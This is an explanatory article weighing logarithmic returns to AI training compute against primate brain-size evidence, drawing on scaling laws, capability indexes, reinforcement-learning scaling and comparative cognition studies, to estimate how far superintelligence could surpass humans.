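# Logarithmic returns to compute and brain size, and how far superintelligence could exceed humans

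## What is the argument from logarithmic returns?

The ability of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends heavily on how much computation developers use to train them on text. Ability tends to rise by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply that computation by ten, so each step requires ten times as much computation as the one before. Someone who reasons from this pattern will expect even very large increases in computing power to bring modest gains.

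Comparing human brains with those of other apes seems to count against logarithmic returns. The human brain is three to four times larger than the brains of great apes, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The ratio of nerve cells is similar, with about 86 billion in people and an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. Yet people build cities, write sonnets and land rovers on Mars (examples from Wnuk 2015, in *Brain Evolution*), and chimpanzees do none of these things. Someone reasoning from this comparison would expect a small increase in brainpower to bring an enormous gain in ability.

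The two patterns matter together because they give opposite impressions of how capable superintelligence could be. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. If such systems arrive, they might be a little more capable than the most able people, as far above them as people are above chimpanzees, or even further.

### Logarithms, power laws and compute

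Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²¹, which is a one followed by 21 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. The logarithm of a number (here always to base ten) is the power to which ten is raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of a million is 6. Multiplying a number by ten adds one to its logarithm, however large the number is.

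The table below applies this to three OpenAI models, using compute figures from Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on what AI developers get for their spending. The last row is hypothetical and adds one more jump in compute of about the usual size. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the values in that column are calculated from a formula rather than measured on these models.

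| Model | Training compute (operations) | Logarithm of compute | Loss under a power law (GPT-2 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 21.6 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.5 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | 65.3 |
| A model with 70 times GPT-4's compute | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 27.1 | 52.8 |

Each model used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and the logarithm went up by a little under two each time. Ability shows logarithmic returns if it follows the third column, that is, if

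ability = *a* + *b* × log(compute),

where *a* is a starting level and *b* is the gain per tenfold, the ability that each multiplication by ten adds. On that formula GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by about as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, although the later improvement took some 67 times as many additional operations.

A power law is a slightly different relation, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The loss column is based on the assumption that loss falls as compute to the power of minus 0.05, an exponent that Forethought takes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or a factor of about a million. The percentage cut stays the same, but the cut in points shrinks. In the table, loss falls by 19.4 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then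 by 15.3, then by 12.5. Over a few orders of magnitude, a power law with so small an exponent looks much like a logarithm, which is one reason people often speak of the two as if they were the same.

Logarithmic returns diminish, but they never reach a ceiling. A developer who already has ten times as much compute gets a tenth as much ability from one additional operation. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some scale. Gaining 100 points then requires multiplying compute by ten billion, and gaining 1,000 points requires multiplying it by 10^100. An exam score, by contrast, cannot exceed 100 percent with any amount of compute. An argument that AI is limited therefore has to add some other limit to logarithmic returns, and the obvious candidate is the supply of compute.

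### The argument for a limited gap

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his February blog post *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He said these resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses while it works on an answer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in an interview with Latent Space, *Satya Nadella* (2026), that "intelligence is log of compute" is a crude formula that "kind of works".

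Neither man was reporting a measurement of intelligence. Altman based his claim on scaling laws that he described as accurate over many orders of magnitude. The best-known of these laws predict loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, so he was adding the assumption that better prediction means greater intelligence. He also gave no unit for intelligence, so his claim doesn't specify how much a tenfold increase in resources would add. He did not draw a pessimistic conclusion. He wrote that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and get "continuous and predictable gains", and he expected investment to keep growing because he thought each gain was worth far more than the last.

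The pessimistic conclusion needs one more fact, about supply:

1. An AI system's ability grows with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount.
2. The resources still available are finite, and allow only so many further tenfold increases.
3. The ability still to come is the gain per tenfold multiplied by the number of tenfold increases left, and that is a limited amount.
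4. So AI can exceed human ability only by a limited margin.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an early version of the argument under the name "intelligence fizzle". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could vastly exceed humans, presents it as a position to take seriously but does not hold it himself. In his version, an AI works on improving itself. If an amount of work *w* yields a return of log(*w*), and the AI adds that return to its next effort, the next return is log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000, the returns are 3, then 3.0013, then 3.0013 again to four decimal places, so self-improvement stalls almost at once. This result depends on treating one unit of ability as equal to one unit of work. If every gain in ability instead let the AI multiply its compute by ten, it would keep improving for as long as more compute was available.

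Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length. The philosopher David Thorstad has since come fairly close in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He supports diminishing returns with examples from chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. He also argues that proportional returns would have an absurd implication. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Few people would say that they had. This is good evidence against proportional returns, but weaker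 evidence for logarithmic returns in particular, because many other curves also rise more slowly than a straight line.

On the supply of compute, Thorstad gives three reasons to expect growth to slow. Packing in more transistors demands more energy than circuits can safely take, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He says these reasons do not make explosive growth physically impossible. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is why researchers often measure effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result. Effective compute could therefore keep growing even after chips and power reach a limit.

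Even if every premise holds, the remaining gains could be limited but still large. If effective compute can grow by six more orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase adds half a standard deviation of ability (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test), the total gain is three standard deviations. That is roughly the distance between an average person and the best in a group of 700. If each tenfold increase adds five standard deviations, the total gain is thirty, which is far outside the human range. Returns are logarithmic and resources are finite in both cases, so concluding that superintelligence will be only modestly superhuman also requires knowing the gain per tenfold increase.

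### The argument from chimpanzees

The opposing argument runs through the same kind of steps:

1. People can do things that chimpanzees cannot begin to do.
2. The human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, an increase of about half an order of magnitude.
3. So a small increase in the resources of a mind can bring an enormous increase in what it can do.
4. Developers can increase the resources of AI systems by several orders of magnitude.
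5. So AI could exceed human ability by an enormous margin.

Some researchers on animal minds accept that ability can be inferred from brain size. Jessica Cantlon, a developmental neuroscientist, holds that people have underestimated how far gradual, quantitative change can produce "big leaps in intelligence". According to CMU's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, she argues that small increases in processing power are enough to produce such leaps.

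Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from the fourfold difference in brain size alone, because most of what separates people from chimpanzees is almost certainly better algorithms. He draws a narrower conclusion from the fossil record, that greater intelligence does not always require exponentially greater resources. Getting from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size on top of millions of years of improved algorithms. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* (a comparison he himself calls badly oversimplified).

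That seems right, but it doesn't refute the logarithmic pattern in AI, which describes what happens when developers add compute to a given method. Evolution was changing the method and the size of the brain together. A fourfold increase in size could therefore accompany a huge gain in ability even if size alone would have added very little.

The step from chimpanzees to AI is also open to doubt. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a "zero-to-one difference", which cannot happen a second time. His leading example is language, which no later species can gain from scratch once one species has it. If so, we can't use the size of the first leap to predict the size of the next.

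### What would decide between them

Taken at face value, the two arguments are compatible. Logarithmic returns describe the shape of a curve, whereas the chimpanzee comparison, if it is about resources at all, describes how steep the curve is. If half an order of magnitude more resources accounts for the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans, then six orders of magnitude would produce at least ten such gaps with returns that are logarithmic throughout.

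If this combination of claims were right, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have been at least three times the gap between a human and a chimpanzee, because GPT-4 used nearly two orders of magnitude more compute. Forethought describes the improvement as a "very perceptible leap", which is much less than that. Something in the combination must be wrong, and there are several candidates.

One or both of the patterns may not be real, or may not hold over the range the arguments depend on. The AI pattern comes from particular tests over a limited range of compute, and the conclusion about superintelligence extends it well beyond that range. The chimpanzee pattern comes from comparing two species, which differ in much besides brain size. As Yudkowsky remarks, all the most impressive returns on intelligence come from a single species, and it is hard to draw a curve through so little data.

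The two patterns also probably don't measure the same thing. Brain size is a property of an organ, while training compute is the total computation used in learning. The outcomes differ too, because researchers usually test an AI model by itself, whereas human achievements like the Moon landing took many people working together. Yudkowsky points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so part of what people credit to the human brain comes from large populations that pass on what they know.

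Finally, a test score may be a poor guide to what a mind can do. The writer Gwern objects to arguments from diminishing returns in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. Forethought also accepts that real-world impact may grow much faster with resources than scores do, and Nadella says that the true test of a model is whether people can do valuable new things with it. Yudkowsky gives the example of chimpanzees, which cannot represent the number thirty-seven at all. Gaining such concepts might raise a mind's score on a scale of general ability by only a few points, in line with every earlier rise, even though the mind could now learn all of arithmetic.

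## How much ability does ten times more compute buy?

The gain from ten times more compute looks tiny on some measures of ability and considerable on others. Most of the early work used loss, which a developer can calculate for any language model on any text. Later work has used test scores and indexes that combine many tests.

### Scaling laws for loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out the best-known early scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text, and found that loss fell as a power law in each of three resources:

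- loss ∝ *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- loss ∝ *D*^−0.095, where *D* is the amount of training text
- loss ∝ *C*^−0.050, where *C* is training compute

Each law applies when the other resources do not limit the model's performance. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The earlier figures for compute come from the last exponent. Ten times as much compute cuts loss by 11 percent, and halving loss takes a million times as much. By the same calculation, halving loss takes about 1,500 times as much text or 9,000 times as many parameters.

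Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula with parameters and text together:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

They concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The constant 1.69 matters more for the question of returns. It is an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself, so more compute can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.69.

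Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. If a developer splits it optimally between parameters and text, the formula implies that excess loss falls as compute to the power of minus 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the excess by 30 percent, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. Total loss falls far more slowly. It drops by 6 percent when compute rises from 10²² to 10²³ operations, and by only 2.5 percent from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

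### Ord's case that this is poor scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay on the scaling paradox, regards these returns as extremely poor. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving loss doubles accuracy. With OpenAI's exponent, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Roughly speaking, computer scientists call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power rather than exponentially. But the powers they meet in practice rarely exceed three, and Ord doubts that many of them would call a problem tractable if the power were 20.

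Ord makes a similar complaint about test scores. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Ord associates this pattern with brute-force methods that try every possible solution in turn. He is also unimpressed that each GPT generation is visibly better than the last, because in any other part of life, he says, people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources.

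Ord describes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling", but he does not conclude that developers were wrong to scale. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast.

I would put it differently for loss than for test scores.

The argument from loss is the weaker of the two, because taking the reciprocal of total loss counts the unpredictability of text as the model's inaccuracy. On Hoffmann's formula, a model trained with 10²² operations has a loss of about 2.14, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69. Doubling Ord's measure of accuracy would mean halving the model's loss to 1.07, which is impossible with any amount of compute. But 70 times more compute would remove nearly half of the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, which sounds like a decent return. Neither measure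 is obviously right, so we can't tell from the loss curves alone whether scaling is poor.

### Where loss and ability come apart

Developers still track loss closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and he published the company's loss figures to support this. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

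In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes this as evidence that pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, is still improving models. That seems right, and it counts against 2025 claims that pretraining had stalled. But the figures are rates per year, and more compute, better data and better methods could each have contributed to the acceleration, so we can't use them to work out the gain from ten times more compute.

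Loss also doesn't reflect much of what developers now do to improve models. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, gives examples from his post. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

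### A single scale for ability

A capability index gets closer to what people mean by ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). No single benchmark works for long comparisons, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using the formula

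score = σ(*s* × (ability − difficulty))

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *s* is 1, a model one unit more able should score 73 percent, and a model two units more able should score 88 percent.

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. Because the units are arbitrary, Ho and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit doesn't use compute, so no relation with compute is built directly into the index, although the choice of scale might still affect the shape of the curve.

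To measure returns, Ho and colleagues fit a second formula:

ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

The logarithm is natural, so *k* is the gain from multiplying compute by about 2.72, and 2.303*k* is the gain from multiplying it by ten. They estimated *k* within three families of Meta models, each containing four models that share a training recipe, and also across all models with known compute. The table converts their results to gains per tenfold increase and shows how much compute would have to grow, with nothing else changing, to gain 1.05 units, the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

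| Models compared | *k* | Gain per tenfold (index units) | Compute for a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6,300 times |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 520 times |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 | 120 times |

Within a model family, ten times more compute raises the index score by an average of a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, GPT-5 scores 150, and a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points. Neither version has a maximum score.

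The last column shows that a small error in the slope *k* leads to a large error in the compute needed to reach a given level. The gain per tenfold increase in compute for LLaMA 2 is less than twice the gain for LLaMA 3.1, but the compute required for the same improvement differs by a factor of more than 30.

### Within families and across them

Comparisons within families are the best evidence on what compute does by itself, because the data and methods stay the same while the models get bigger. But the average comes from only twelve models, all from one company, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope. They trust that estimate less than the others but had no strong reason to drop it. When they included distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of other models, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a *k* of 0.15, and the average barely changed.

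Four models per family are also too few to show whether the trend is a straight line. A straight line would probably fit four points quite well even if each tenfold increase in compute added slightly less ability than the one before, or slightly more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the relation might not be linear, and that better methods might change the slope as well as the starting level.

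Comparing all models provides many more data points, but newer models have tended to use both more compute and better methods, so a simple line attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. Ho and colleagues expect this to bias the figure of 0.22 upward. They also tried a regression that added release date as a second variable. It attributes 0.37 units a year to better methods, equivalent to needing about 20 times less compute each year for the same ability, and those two numbers imply a *k* of only about 0.12. They warn that compute and methods improved together so closely that a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

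Some recent models do not fit the pattern. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 is more than half a unit higher on the index. This happened because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. GPT-5 also matched xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute.

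Training compute has become harder to count. Epoch AI notes that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 percent of the total, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, generating artificial training data and distillation. Published totals often leave some of this out, so a chart of ability against training compute can place a recent model too far to the left and overstate how much it gained from its compute.

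### Gains on individual tests

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models from many developers on two benchmarks. For each tenfold increase in estimated training compute, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and by about 17 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The MATH Level 5 trend was much noisier.

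These comparisons are across model families, so better methods account for part of the gains. Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute. The sample also leaves out many of the best models, including o1, because their developers have not released enough information to estimate their compute.

The gain of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute applies only above 10²⁴ operations. Below that, most models struggled to beat random guessing, which gives 25 percent on a test with four options, and some did worse because they misinterpreted the question format. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a model that started at 25 percent would reach 100 percent after a little more than six tenfold increases.

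The logistic formula behind the index explains why the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute varies so much. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an ability gain of 0.39 units raises a score of 50 percent to about 60, but a score of 95 percent only to about 96.5. Because the same gain can raise scores on different tests by very different amounts, the figures for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 describe those tests over a particular range and are not a reliable guide far beyond that range.

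The index also correlates with the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By Ho and colleagues' fit, ten times more compute multiplies this length by about four. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models across families and estimates a factor of about five.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

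Developers can also add compute after pretraining, either by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to both from the charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models.

On the o1 charts, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 percent to 66 percent. At that rate, getting from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart showed a similar rate for o1 and its successor o3 on another version of the exam, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26 percent to 88 percent. So a tenfold increase in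 compute raised accuracy by about 30 points when OpenAI used it for inference, and by about 16 when OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning.

Ord found the same ratio when he compared o1 and o3 directly. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 could match o1's performance with about a third as much reasoning text. Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore improved performance about as much as three times more inference.

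Ord then compares both with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching that step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This is the least certain of Ord's numbers. He calls it an educated guess, and one of the two studies was about programs that play board games.

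Low returns didn't matter much at first because developers were spending so little on reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase might raise the total cost of training from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. But once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected developers to get perhaps another jump or two from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive. They would then depend mainly on inference, which they pay for every time someone uses the model. Other researchers are less worried about this. Redwood Research, for example, published *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

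Controlled experiments give a different picture of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how the success rate on mathematics problems rises during training. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

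*R* is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been made, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a model with a tenth of *C*mid has made 9 percent of the possible gain, a model at *C*mid 50 percent, and a model with ten times *C*mid 91 percent. These two tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, and the next adds 8. Someone who saw only the first two would think returns were logarithmic.

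Ord also suspects that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of a larger S-curve, so he may agree with Khatri and colleagues about the shape. Their experiments cast more doubt on a fixed exchange rate between compute and ability. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, while other changes mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in the same experiments needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute to overtake a smaller one. Ord's figure of 10,000 times therefore probably describes OpenAI's methods and models at the time, and better methods could lower it.

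An S-curve is still worse than a logarithm for anyone who keeps one model and one recipe and only adds compute, because the gains eventually stop. It is harder to say whether developers will reach that ceiling in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a logarithmic formula and finds that both fit the observed range almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only late in training, well beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Predictions made by extending the curves past the data were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute, and less so for coding and planning. Doubling compute is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so we can't tell from these tests which curve holds over even one further tenfold increase.

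## How closely does brain size track intelligence across primates?

Evidence on the returns to brain size comes mostly from comparing existing species. AI developers can train a small model and a large one by the same method to see what the extra compute adds, but researchers can't run an equivalent experiment on monkeys. Primates are well suited to these comparisons because their brains range from about 2 grams in mouse lemurs to about 500 grams in gorillas and around 1,350 grams in people, yet most rely on sight and can use their hands well enough to take the same tests.

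### Pooled tests, standard tests and field reports

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists gave each puzzle to only a few species at a time. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined such experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques) of nonhuman primates. They sorted the experiments into nine kinds of problem. In one, an animal had to move food along a bent wire, and in another it had to work out which of several crossed strings led to food. Small changes in procedure can affect the results, so they compared genera only within nearly identical experiments, which produced 30 separate rankings.

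Deaner and colleagues found that some genera did better than others overall, with the great apes ahead, but that no genus excelled at one particular kind of problem. We would expect a genus to do so if a test merely suited its eyesight or appetite. Discover lists orangutans first among nonhuman primates, followed by chimpanzees, spider monkeys and gorillas. Spider monkeys' brains are about a quarter the size of gorillas', so their higher rank is evidence against brain size alone determining intelligence. But they appear in only three of the 30 rankings, so I wouldn't give their rank much weight.

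Giving one standard test to many species avoids the problem of combining results, but one or two tasks cover only a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

Researchers also estimate a species' intelligence by counting how often published field reports describe it using tools, deceiving others, learning from others or inventing new behaviour. Such counts exist for hundreds of bird and primate species, and they correlate with one another, according to *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010). They also correlate with brain size, according to the review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025). However, species that people have watched for far longer have more reports, so analysts have to correct for research effort.

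### Brain size with and without a correction for the body

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and for a long time biologists took this as proof that they had to correct for body size. Dividing brain mass by body mass doesn't work. Marmosets, which few people regard as clever monkeys, have brains that make up about 2.7 percent of their body mass, against 2 percent in humans, as BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) points out. Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ) instead. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size:

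expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^0.667

with both masses in grams. An animal ten times heavier should then have a brain 4.6 times heavier. If its brain is only three times heavier, its EQ is lower. EQ gives humans the top place, but it also ranks rhesus monkeys above gorillas.

Deaner and three colleagues tested EQ in 2007 by checking how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general ability scores from the pooled experiments. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the outer layer often called the thinking part, were both good predictors. The measures that controlled for body size were not, according to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, and changing the statistical assumptions made no difference. The researchers had expected the neocortex to predict ability better than the whole brain, but it didn't.

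Deaner warned against taking this too literally. He thought that larger bodies probably need some extra brain to run them, and that he had too few species to say how much. He claimed that correcting completely for body size is almost certainly a mistake.

Carel van Schaik, who worked on both of these studies, later estimated the correction for body size with another team, and in 2021 they argued for abandoning EQ. They compared the sexes in primate species where males are much heavier than females. If the two sexes are about equally able, any difference in their brain size is due to the difference in body size. Brain mass rose only as body mass to the power of about 0.27, so a body ten times heavier needs a brain 1.9 times heavier, not 4.6 times.

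van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, give the resulting formula for the part of the brain that serves the body, 0.065 × (body mass)^0.27. For a primate of 100 kilograms this comes to about 1.5 grams, whereas Jerison's formula expects a brain of 260 grams. Subtracting 1.5 grams from an ape's brain changes almost nothing, and the corrected measure has a correlation above 0.98 with plain brain mass.

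Such a small correction for body size is hard to believe for mammals in general. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) uses southern elephant seals to argue that body size matters. Males have brains averaging 1,431 grams and females 899 grams. Unless the males are much cleverer, their larger bodies must account for hundreds of grams of the difference. Measures that adjust for body size have also done well in some groups other than primates. Across 39 species of carnivore, for example, relative brain size predicted which animals could solve a problem. The case against EQ is therefore strongest within primates.

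### Two self-control tasks, 36 species

In the best-known standard test, published in 2014 as *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and many colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, most of them primates. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. It failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque tube to get food from inside. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and bumped into the tube.

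Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Among primates, it explained between 55 and 68 percent of the variation between species, depending on which score the researchers used. Brain volume corrected for body mass explained considerably less. The size of a species' social groups did not strongly predict success, but among primates the variety of its diet did.

These percentages come from a method that corrects for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans probably all inherited large brains and good self-control from a common ancestor, so counting them as four independent pieces of evidence would exaggerate the link. At least a third of the variation comes from something other than brain size.

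The elephants had by far the largest brains in the sample but did badly on the A-not-B task, the opposite of what one would expect from the primate results alone.

The A-not-B task may also have been too hard to separate many of the species. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalyses the scores and reports that only the anthropoids (monkeys and apes) did better than guessing. The six species of lemurs and their relatives did not, nor did the three species of birds. The paper also reports that brain size predicted self-control only among anthropoids, but MacLean's results show this only for the A-not-B task, not for the cylinder task or the two combined.

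Other researchers object to calling this self-control, which usually means the ability to turn down a small reward now for a larger one later. To avoid bumping into a transparent tube, an animal only has to hold back one movement, which *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* places at the undemanding end of the same family of skills. *The comparative science of “self-control”* praises MacLean's data but denies that they show how self-control evolved. This matters less for the question of returns to brain size, because the tasks only need to measure something that depends on general ability. But it does mean that the 55 to 68 percent applies to two simple tasks and not to intelligence as a whole.

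### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a quick way to count them. They dissolved brain tissue into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted a sample.

Her counts showed that brain mass increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier in rodents but only about 11 times heavier in primates. Doubling brain mass therefore adds about 95 percent more neurons in primates, compared with about 56 percent in rodents.

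The difference comes from the size of the neurons. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons on average, while neurons in larger primate brains stay about the same size. The number of other brain cells, unlike the number of neurons, scales with mass in the same way across all the mammals studied. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2015), in *Corrigendum*, report that the mass of a brain structure rises with the number of these other cells raised to the power of 1.05, which is nearly proportional.

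This helps explain why brain size alone predicts intelligence so well within primates. If intelligence depends on the number of neurons, weighing a primate's brain is almost as good as counting them. But brain mass would be very misleading for comparing a monkey with a large rodent.

Herculano-Houzel also found that the human brain fits the primate pattern. It has the mass predicted for its number of neurons, and its cortex has the expected volumes of grey and white matter. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the cortex also holds about the share of neurons expected for a primate, and that share is not the highest among primates. The human brain does stand out in its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. These counts don't show how the neurons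 connect or whether their number explains why people outperform other apes.

### Elephants, whales and crows

If intelligence depends on neurons, researchers still have to decide which measure to use. Three candidates are the total number in the brain, the number in the cortex, and the density (neurons per gram). Animals distantly related to primates are a useful test because they can rank high on one measure and low on another.

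Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a person's. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. If people are more intelligent than elephants, this is a reason to compare cortical neurons rather than total neurons.

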